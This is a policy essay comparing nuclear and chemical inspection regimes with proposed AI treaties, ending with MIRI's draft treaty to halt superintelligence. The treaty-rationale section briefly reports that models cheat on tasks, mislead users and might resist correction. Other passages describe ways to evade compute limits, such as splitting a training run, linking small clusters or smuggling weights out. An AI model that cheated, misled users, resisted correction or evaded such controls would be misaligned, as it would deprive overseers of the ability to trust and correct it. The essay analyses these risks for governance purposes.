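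Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed in Cairo on 9 September on how inspections could resume, but the three governments went ahead. Attempts in the Council to extend the sanctions relief failed, and the sanctions returned on 28 September (27 September in New York). A joint statement by the three and the United States, in Iran Watch's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), described the restrictions in the six restored resolutions as legally binding. Russia and China said the procedure was invalid.

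Snapback is the closest anyone has come to Baruch's idea of punishment without a veto. It worked as its designers intended, but it could only restore sanctions, and inspectors gained no further access to the uranium.

### What inspectors can see in late 2026

For a few weeks in autumn 2025, the situation seemed to be improving. On 19 November, Grossi told the Board that inspectors were back in Iran and had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). The next day, the Board demanded that Iran account for its uranium, including its location and form. That same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

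On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader. The heaviest fighting wound down in April. In June the two sides signed a memorandum on how to end the war, and Grossi announced that inspections would go ahead, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. The inspections did not go ahead, at least at the bombed sites. In its June resolution (IAEA, 2026), the Board regretted that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance in 12 months.

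The Board finally referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against (Al-Monitor, 2026). This was the first referral of Iran in 20 years, according to *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026). Russia and China had supported the 2006 referral. Both have a veto in the Council, so a referral they oppose is unlikely to lead to new penalties. Iran rejected the resolution's legal basis. The resolution also backed a diplomatic settlement, according to *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (bne IntelliNews, 2026).

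As of late November, the inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites. They last visited Iran from 12 to 15 September, when they inspected the nuclear power station at Bushehr. The Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes Bushehr as the only place they have inspected since June 2025, but they also visited undamaged facilities that autumn.

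The agency's last figure for Iran's most dangerous material is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, which fits Grossi's estimate that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors should check such material every month, but they have now missed some 17 checks in a row. They also do not know where another 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium is, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Grossi reported that the agency cannot conclude that Iran has diverted no material. Under the model agreement, that would be enough for a report to the Council, although it is not evidence that Iran has diverted any.

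The four Western powers accuse Iran of "stonewalling". They cite Grossi, who says no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out of the damaged buildings (The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026)). Iran says it cannot be expected to open its nuclear sites while the American president is threatening to bomb them. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suspects that the request to visit is meant to show the Americans how well their weapons worked (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026)). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency had no right to demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes.

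Iran's concern about the danger is reasonable, but its legal argument is weaker. The model agreement lets a state limit access in unusual circumstances, but the state and the agency must then promptly arrange another way for the inspectors to do their job. This justifies a delay and special arrangements, such as those agreed in Cairo, but not an open-ended refusal. Grossi has proposed a step-by-step return, but Iran now wants a wider political settlement first.

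AI inspections would carry the same danger. The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. The timing does not prove that the findings caused the attacks, and inspectors did not choose the targets. But a state that gives an international agency the address and layout of every large data centre is also creating a list that its enemies could use to plan attacks. If it expects an attack after an unfavourable report, it has a reason to keep inspectors out.

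The bombing physically stopped enrichment at the plants it destroyed, which neither the Council's 2006 order nor the Board had managed to do. But as a result, outsiders know less about Iran's highly enriched uranium. In early June 2025, the agency could say how much Iran had declared and where most of it was. Eighteen months later, nobody outside Iran can say publicly with any confidence where it is.

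### How much credit the inspectors deserve

Defenders of the IAEA can point to how few countries have the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have it in the 1970s. Today nine do. North Korea is the only one of them that built its weapons after joining the NPT, and it had to openly expel the inspectors before it could use the fuel they were monitoring. No state is known to have secretly taken enough material for a bomb from a plant under inspection and built one. Governments that wanted to cheat had to build separate, hidden plants, which took years and gave foreign intelligence services a chance to find them.

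The agency has a less impressive record of finding those hidden plants. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance up to that year: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Only the North Korean case began with the agency's own measurements. Iraq's programme came to light after the country lost a war, a new government disclosed Romania's small experiment, and exiles revealed Iran's programme. Western and Israeli intelligence uncovered the Libyan and Syrian cases.

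The inspectors were very useful once someone had told them where to look. Iran could dismiss accusations from exiles or the CIA as propaganda much more easily than it could dismiss uranium particles collected on a cotton swab. In 2006 the inspectors' findings helped persuade Russia and China to vote against Iran, even though both traded with it. An AI agency would still be worth having if it could only confirm or refute other people's tips.

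It is much harder to establish whether safeguards deter governments from trying in the first place. Six cases in half a century could mean that the risk of discovery deters most cheats, or that some cheats succeed in hiding. Counting nuclear powers doesn't settle the question, because many countries had other reasons to do without the bomb, such as American protection, the expense or a lack of enemies. The countries that most wanted the bomb could also stay out of the treaty, as India, Pakistan and Israel did, so the members' good record partly reflects who chose to join.

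Deterrence also requires consequences reasonably soon after detection. After its finding against Iran in June 2025, the Board took 454 days to report to the Security Council. Outsiders have often had time for such delays with uranium, because a secret weapons programme usually takes many years. The invented company in X needs 100 days for its training run, so it could have completed four such runs before the Board sent its report.

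## What the chemical weapons and US-Russian nuclear treaties allow inspectors to do

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors should be inside a suspect building within five days of a complaint. Any party can make a complaint about any other, including the great powers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out inspections for its 193 member states. By July 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of every chemical weapon its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

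The inspectors also have to visit private factories, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint ink and can be turned into mustard gas in one step. The convention sorts the chemicals it monitors into three schedules, according to their danger and the size of their civilian market. Sarin is in Schedule 1, thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2, and Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War gas that plastics makers now use in bulk.

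Companies report what they make to their own government, which passes the figures to The Hague. Inspectors then check a selection of plants. They give 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and may stay for four days. For a Schedule 3 plant, they give five days' notice and may stay for only 24 hours. Software picks the Schedule 3 plants partly at random, so no company can rule out an inspection. The convention limits each country's combined visits to Schedule 3 plants and other large organic chemical plants to three a year plus 5 per cent of the number of such plants it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 of these plants would get at most eight visits a year.

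Before the pandemic, the OPCW made about 240 industrial inspections a year. These inspections give it no authority over AI companies, even where their models could help someone design a nerve agent. Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the OPCW cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its safety tests.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Routine inspections cover only sites that a state has declared. For other sites, the convention lets one party request a short-notice "challenge inspection" in another. Under Article IX, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and 41-state Executive Council. The request must identify the site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion.

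The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which otherwise goes ahead. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31, who must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the vote. In the Security Council, by contrast, a single ally with a veto can protect an accused government.

The director-general must warn the accused state at least 12 hours before the team lands. No inspector may come from either of the two states in the dispute. From the landing onwards, the state has to meet these deadlines, set out in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*:

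| Hours after landing | What the state must have done |
|---|---|
| 12 | Started to record every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 | Accepted the boundary that the accuser drew around the site, or proposed another |
| 36 | Brought the inspectors to the boundary |
| 108 | Let them in |

The inspectors may then work for up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees. If the two sides have not agreed on the boundary after three days at the site, the state's version applies, but it must enclose the whole area that the accuser named.

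Inside, the state and the inspectors negotiate what the team may see, which the convention calls managed access. The state may clear papers from desks, cover equipment, log off its computers and limit the analysis of samples to whether a listed chemical is present. It can ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the thing is unrelated to the suspected breach, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

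These rules would need changes before anyone used them on a data centre. A chemist can test the air around a covered tank, but a covered server reveals little except its heat and electricity use. If the company in X logged off its computers, it would hide what the inspectors had come to see. The limit on sample analysis is a more useful precedent, because it lets inspectors get a yes or no answer to the question that matters without learning the recipe. The checks at the gate would hardly help, because they cover vehicles but exempt people on foot and their private cars. An employee could carry the model weights past the inspectors on a portable drive.

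The inspection timetable is also poorly suited to training runs. Suppose state Y asks for an inspection when the run in X is 20 days old, and X delays entry for as long as it is allowed. The inspectors get in 25 days into the run and have to leave at 28 and a half days, about ten hours before the run crosses the threshold. An AI treaty with a FLOP threshold would have to let inspectors stay, or prohibit preparing a run that will exceed the threshold.

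### Why nobody has asked for one

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although governments have often accused one another of breaking the convention. Early on, some officials and analysts warned that the procedure would lose its power to deter if it went unused for long.

The accusing government takes most of the risk. It has to reveal some of its intelligence, and the accused government then has up to five days to remove evidence. If the inspectors find nothing, a guilty government can cite their report to its critics. The Council also reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and can consider making it pay part of the cost. The accused can also respond by requesting an inspection of a site that the accuser would rather keep private.

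Milder procedures carry less of this risk. A party can put written questions to another, which has ten days to answer. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states questioned Russia this way about the poisoning of opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia answered with questions of its own.

In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites in Syria, a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for a challenge inspection instead. It also questions the choice of one target, the Barzah research centre, which OPCW inspectors had visited twice in the previous year without reporting a breach. An inspection would have been lawful and produced evidence other countries could trust. But it could not have punished anybody, and punishment was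 a large part of what the three governments wanted.

### What the OPCW could do to Syria

If inspectors establish a breach, the OPCW's members can suspend a state's rights in the organisation, recommend joint measures against it and take a grave case to the Security Council. The case of Syria shows that these powers have limited effect.

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes and Russia to propose disarmament instead. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals within a year, but it kept some back, and more attacks followed. In April 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend its right to vote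 and hold office.

The penalty came four years after the attacks and took away Syria's vote in an organisation whose decisions it was already ignoring. Attempts to impose harsher penalties failed in the Security Council, where, as Wasil notes, Russia had pledged to support Syria. The inspectors got real cooperation only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited them in.

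In 2024 the United States determined that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed its own sanctions. According to Wasil, however, the OPCW did not officially investigate the alleged violations.

### How American law limits the inspectors

A government that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must still secure inspectors' access to factories it does not own. The way the United States does this matters for AI because many leading AI developers are based there.

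The US *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* requires the State Department, the national authority for the convention, to authorise every inspection. An FBI agent accompanies each team. Staff from the environmental protection and workplace safety agencies may not join, presumably because companies would be less willing to admit inspectors if a chemical weapons inspection could lead to fines for environmental or safety violations.

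The owner can refuse entry "for any reason or no reason". The government then needs a warrant from a judge, and what it must prove depends on the type of inspection. For a routine inspection it needs an administrative warrant, which requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. The judge must issue one promptly if the plant is of a kind that has to report its chemicals and the OPCW chose it by the proper method. For a challenge inspection the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires evidence giving probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. Much of that evidence would have to come from the foreign state that made the accusation, which may not want an American judge to read its intelligence reports. Once an inspection is authorised, it is illegal to wilfully obstruct it.

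Warrants are compatible with the convention, which requires the greatest access that a state's constitution allows. Another clause in the Act lets the President refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The convention gives states no such right, though they may protect their secrets during a challenge inspection. A president who used this power would therefore break the treaty, even though US law allows the refusal.

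The Act also forbids anyone to send samples to a laboratory outside the country. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that the OPCW relies on a network of designated laboratories for independent analysis. Independence is hard to demonstrate if every laboratory involved is in the country under suspicion. The same restriction would make more sense for AI, because a copy of a model's weights is the whole product, whereas a chemical sample is a tiny part of a factory's output. Few governments would let inspectors take a copy home, so inspectors would have to test the model where it is.

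Companies get some protection against leaks. If a firm makes a plausible case that an inspector revealed its secrets, the US government has to disprove it or pay compensation. The Act requires at least ten years of sanctions against an inspector whose conduct has made the government liable. Inspectors also may not look at research data unless the convention requires it. An AI treaty could copy the compensation scheme, but it could hardly exempt research data, since a training run consists almost entirely of such data.

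### What a court might ask of an order to stop

Stopping a training run or deleting a model interferes with a company far more than an inspection does. No American court appears to have ruled on an order under a treaty to do either, so lawyers have to argue from older cases on other subjects.

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, which means 67 if all 100 are there. The Chemical Weapons Convention got 74 votes, after the Senate had attached 28 conditions. Presidents have also made binding agreements, mostly on trade, with the approval of simple majorities in both houses of Congress. Whether they could do so for an agreement that lets foreigners close an American data centre is disputed.

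An international ruling does not automatically become American law. In 2004 the International Court of Justice told the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court held that the ruling did not bind American courts, because neither the relevant treaties nor any statute made it enforceable there. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, that August. A treaty body's order to stop an AI system would therefore need a statute behind it, and an American official would probably have to issue the command. Congress might try to give the body's orders direct legal effect, but this would be open to challenge. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, as enforceable law, partly because it doubted that Congress could hand lawmaking to an international body.

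US officials usually need a warrant to inspect a business against its owner's will. The Supreme Court makes an exception for a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and gun dealing. The government could argue that frontier AI qualifies for this exception once it needs a licence, and a company would reply that an industry this new has no tradition of close supervision.

The government would have a stronger case for acting quickly. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut down a dangerous surface mine immediately, because the owner could get a hearing soon afterwards. An emergency order to halt a training run could also take effect immediately, with a hearing soon after.

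The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but a temporary stop does not automatically count as a taking. The Court reached that conclusion in 2002 about a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe, which lasted much longer than the 100-day run in X. It is less certain that the government could order deletion without paying, because the Court has recognised trade secrets as property, and weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce look similar. The government would answer that nobody has a right to keep something made illegally. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition models it had trained on its users' pictures, but the company settled, so no court tested the order.

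Free speech is the least certain point. Appeals courts have held that computer code written by people can be speech, but that the government may regulate what the code does. No human wrote a model's weights or can read them, and it is still an open question whether they count as speech. A company would have a stronger claim if the government forbade it to publish its weights than if the government stopped it from training the model. The government's legal position may therefore be weakest just before publication, which is its last chance to freeze the model.

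### The INF Treaty

The US-Russian nuclear treaties avoided most of these difficulties because inspectors went mainly to military bases and counted items the governments owned. The two countries inspected each other, with no international agency involved.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Each side's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles.

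The United States and the Soviet Union could each make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 altogether. Each could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. The Americans lived at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk still made a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, but one of its stages closely resembled part of a banned missile, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine to tell them apart. In March 1990 the factory sent missiles out even though the inspectors wanted to scan them first. The inspectors could only protest and report home. Diplomats then agreed on procedures for using the machine, and the inspections continued.

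The treaty created a Special Verification Commission, where representatives of the two governments met to discuss disputes. It had no judge or chairman with a casting vote, so it could not settle a dispute unless both governments agreed.

This mattered once the inspections ended, as planned, in 2001. The ban had no end date, but from then on each side had to rely on its own satellites and spies to check compliance. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and complained that American launchers in Romania, built for defensive missiles, could also fire cruise missiles.

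American officials explained publicly only in late 2018 that Russia had tested the missile in two stages. They said Russia first fired it from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 kilometres. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile of banned range. The commission met in 2016 and 2017 without result. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher near Moscow and said the range was 480 kilometres. The Americans replied that looking at a missile on the ground does not show how far it can fly.

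In February 2019 the United States gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and Russia suspended its own participation. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. In 2025 Russia dropped its promise not to be the first to deploy such missiles.

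The dispute lasted five years, and Russia deployed the missile in the meantime. A company could evade an AI treaty in a similar way by splitting one large training run into two, each under the threshold. Inspectors who looked at the two runs separately would find nothing wrong.

### New START, from inspections to expiry

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

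On a typical visit, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and the crew opened its nose with the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count them without seeing how they were built. This kind of managed access worked even though the two countries were enemies. They completed 328 inspections and sent each other more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons.

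The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States asked to restart them, and Russia refused. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission, which like its predecessors decided by consensus, could not resolve the dispute because Russia had not met the Americans there since October 2021. In January 2023 the US State Department told Congress that Russia was in breach, as Wasil and colleagues describe. The next month Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*, he argued that Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. In response, the Americans stopped sharing data and revoked the Russian inspectors' visas.

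Both governments said they would still respect the limits. Neither could check any longer, except from a distance.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty ran out. Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. DW (2026) quoted him the same day calling it "badly negotiated" and asking for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reported that Russia's foreign minister promised to observe the old limits for as long as the United States did. An American official said the United States could enlarge its deployed arsenal if the president chose. Washington also wants a treaty that covers China's growing arsenal, but China answered that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage.

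The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no concrete agreement, Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among the three countries, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A week after the summit, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said nobody had yet scheduled three-way consultations on nuclear risks, the news agency Bashinform reported.

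### One agency for everyone, or rivals who inspect each other

Inspectors under the chemical weapons and US-Russian nuclear treaties have no power to stop what they find. An OPCW team that found a working nerve gas plant could only photograph it and write a report, and the American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant had to let the missiles leave. The two arrangements differ in who believes the inspectors and in what happens after they report.

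Governments with no stake in a dispute give more weight to an international agency's findings than to one country's intelligence. When the OPCW blamed the Syrian air force for chemical attacks, 87 states could vote against Syria without relying on the CIA. An agency also serves countries that could never afford their own inspectors, and it can enter private factories in dozens of countries under the same rules. But its members have to agree to act, and most have little reason to confront a great power.

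Rivals such as the United States and Russia can enforce a treaty without persuading anyone else. Each knows what to look for, can afford inspections, and can punish cheating by building the same weapons again. While both countries wanted the treaties, this threat worked better than any the OPCW could make. But carrying it out ends the agreement. The United States answered a banned Russian missile by testing one of its own, which left both countries, and the Europeans within range, facing more missiles than before.

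If the United States and China agreed to pause their largest training runs, they would probably start with an arrangement like the nuclear treaties, since each would want its own experts in the other's data centres. Either could punish a breach by resuming its own runs, which would restart the race. The arrangement would also not cover the company in X unless X was one of the two countries. To deal with a third country, they would need an agency or would have to apply pressure themselves.

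Brazil and Argentina have combined mutual and international inspections since 1991. Their joint nuclear agency sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, while the IAEA inspects both. Each country can check its old rival directly, and other countries do not have to rely on either one's assurances. However, both had largely given up their military nuclear ambitions before they set up the agency, and neither the United States nor China has shown a similar change of mind about AI.

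## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years, has drafted a treaty for governments that want to stop the AI race. It would ban large training runs, put almost all AI chips under inspection and forbid some kinds of AI research. The aim is to prevent artificial superintelligence, which MIRI defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

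The treaty exists in two versions. The website draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and would create an International Superintelligence Agency that any state could join. The November draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), keeps most of the same articles but puts the United States and China in charge. The drafters call their numbers best guesses and expect that governments would spread the rules over several treaties.

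### Why the drafters want a halt

Their case for the treaty starts with how companies make models. Nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line, and no engineer can read a goal in the weights or write one into them. Developers already struggle with easier problems than controlling a superintelligence. Users can still jailbreak models, and some models cheat on tasks or mislead users despite their makers' efforts to prevent it. A company can correct such failures after they happen, but it might not get a second chance with a system that could resist correction.

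Scher and colleagues also argue that no country can prevent superintelligence by stopping only its own development, so the treaty has to cover every country. They estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

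Much of the drafters' argument is that many experts put the chance of human extinction at around 10 per cent, and that no government should accept such a risk. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Most respondents evidently gave a lower figure or none. These estimates are personal judgements about something that has never happened, so they can justify concern but can hardly settle how much a government should give up. It also matters whether the treaty would work. The drafters concede that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence anyway against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves.

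### Limits on training, chips and research

Both drafts set the same limits on the size of a training run:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the authorities.
- From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, the state must report the run before it starts, and the authorities may monitor it.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is forbidden unless the authorities grant an exemption.
- Further training of an existing model, called post-training, is forbidden above 10^23 FLOP.

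The ban would cover models well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly three times the limit. The invented company in X plans to use 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 35 times the limit. It would need permission after 42 minutes of training and would break the ban in just under three days. Under the threshold assumed so far, it would not reach the limit until the 29th day.

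The post-training limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. A treaty can't recall those weights, but it can limit how much people are allowed to improve the models.

To enforce these limits, the draft treaty would control chips. Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, would have to be in a declared building where inspectors can monitor it. States would have 120 days to find all such clusters and move them to declared sites if necessary. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected.

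The number 16 comes from the time it would take to cheat. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second in a common number format. If the chips spend half their capacity on useful work, 16 of them manage:

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.5 = 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP a second

At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in about 15 days and 10^24 in about four years. The drafters' figures are 7.3 days and two years because they assume a less precise format in which the chips work twice as fast. Even two years is a long time to spend secretly training a model that would be out of date by the time it was finished. But the same chips could reach the post-training limit of 10^23 in about five months, or half that in the faster format. The cluster rule therefore does much less to stop somebody from illegally improving a powerful published model.

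A cheat could also link many small clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 chips would need only 15 days to reach 10^24 operations, if their owner could make them work together efficiently over ordinary connections. The drafts count linked clusters as one, and the November draft also limits a cluster's total memory, to make this kind of training harder.

Limits on computing would not hold for long if people kept finding ways to train models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, an amount that 16 unmonitored chips can supply in 15 days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself.

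The treaty would therefore restrict research into better training methods, training across scattered chips, and more efficient AI chips. Officials would classify some of this work as controlled and monitor it, and forbid the rest. The website draft also covers all research into forms of AI other than machine learning. The November draft is narrower and expressly permits work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery.

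The limits on algorithm research are probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. A large training run needs a building full of chips, but a better algorithm may need only a few clever people with ordinary computers. The enforcement plan relies on such people being few, with about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Both drafts also oblige states to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, which the nuclear treaties do not.

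### Who would decide

The two drafts differ most in how they distribute power.

| | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the council | The five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, who may admit others |
| Normal decisions | A majority, with no vetoes | Every member must agree |
| Runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approved if the agency is silent for 30 days, unless it extends the review | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
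| Challenge inspections | Eight of the 15 members | Every member must agree |
| Amendments to the treaty | Any party can block one | The council alone can adopt one |

Under the website draft, eight states could send inspectors into an American data centre even if the United States objected. It is hard to imagine 67 American senators agreeing to that, and the drafters acknowledge that governments might not trust a new agency with that much authority. The November draft removes this obstacle by letting the United States and China protect themselves. China would need an American vote to obtain a challenge inspection in the United States or a formal finding against it. Every other party would be subject to a treaty that the two countries could rewrite between them.

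Even the website draft makes challenge inspections harder to start than the Chemical Weapons Convention does, because MIRI's council would have to vote for an inspection, while under the Convention an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The November draft partly makes up for this by keeping both countries' inspectors at monitored sites and giving both governments everything the treaty's technical staff learn. For hidden sites, each government would have to rely mainly on its own intelligence services.

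If a delay would create a security risk, the director-general could change the training thresholds, the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster or the boundaries of forbidden research with immediate effect, without waiting for either council. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. For example, if researchers discovered a method that cut the computing needed for a powerful model to a tenth, the director-general could lower the ban threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP the same day. A previously legal training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would then be illegal.

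In the website version, the council would then try for 24 hours to reach a consensus before putting the change to a vote. If only ten of the 15 members attended, six votes would be enough to keep the change. In the November version, either the United States or China could end it.

This power suits a field that changes quickly, but national courts could limit its effect. As with the ozone treaty, American judges might refuse to treat the new number as law. An American official might then have to issue a separate rule, and if that took more than a month, the emergency change could expire before any company had to follow it.

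### The company in state X under the draft

Suppose state X has joined the agency in the website draft and declared the company's data centre. Each of the company's 10,000 chips does about as much useful work as an H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed, so the company has roughly 625 times the computing power of the largest cluster that may go unmonitored. Inspectors, cameras and power meters would be in the building before the run began. X would have to report the planned run, and the agency would reject it because of its size.

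If the company starts the run anyway, the inspectors have almost three days to notice before it breaks the ban. X must then report the run and halt it, and the company may resume only with the agency's approval. The agency detects the run and can establish the breach, while X's police carry out the order.

The agency can also order a freeze itself. If monitors see worrying abilities or behaviour in a permitted run, Article IV lets the agency pause that run, or every run of the same kind, until it considers them safe. Article VII requires chips to be powered off if the agency cannot verify what they are doing. These orders would go further than anything the IAEA can issue, but the agency's staff would have no authority to shut systems down themselves. The treaty makes governments responsible for controlling their companies, so a pause order would reach a company through its government.

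Scher and colleagues' verification methods include chips that the council can disable remotely if it cannot verify compliance. These might offer a way around X, but they are not ready, and the council could use them only if its members agreed. The United States and China might together switch off a data centre in X, but the council could not switch off data centres in either of those two countries without that country's consent.

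Unlike Euratom, the EU and the Seabed Authority, neither draft gives the company a court to appeal to. X could complain to the agency's council about a long delay, but a company with an unfriendly government would have nobody to complain on its behalf.

Now suppose the company has hidden its chips in an undeclared building and state Y learns of them on day 20 of the run. If Y asks for a challenge inspection and the council takes up the request immediately, members have 24 hours to agree before they vote. X must open the site within another 24 hours. Inspectors could be inside by day 22, when the run would have used nearly eight times the permitted computing. In the meantime, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site, which would make it harder than under the chemical convention to carry the weights out on a portable drive. But X and Y must both approve the inspectors, so the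 parties would need to agree on a list in advance to prevent X from delaying the inspection.

Y might first ask X for an explanation. X would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it, and an inspection would then begin around day 27. That is still much faster than the IAEA's dealings with Iran, although neither draft sets a deadline for the council to start considering a request.

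If the council finds a breach, it can require closer monitoring, tell X to surrender the chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the treaty calls protective actions. X could refuse the first two. Other states would carry out any sanctions or protective actions.

Article XII lets a party take protective actions if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. These actions include sabotaging a training run over a network, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. They must be necessary and proportionate, and except in an emergency they should come only after measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacking state must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action afterwards, so a party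 would not need its permission to act.

Y also would not have to show that X's model was dangerous. Under both drafts, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. This would include a company that trained a very large model to forecast the weather, unless it had obtained an exemption. The presumption makes the rule simple to apply, but a breach of a numerical limit could become grounds for an air strike. It is doubtful that a treaty could make such a strike lawful, especially against a country that never joined.

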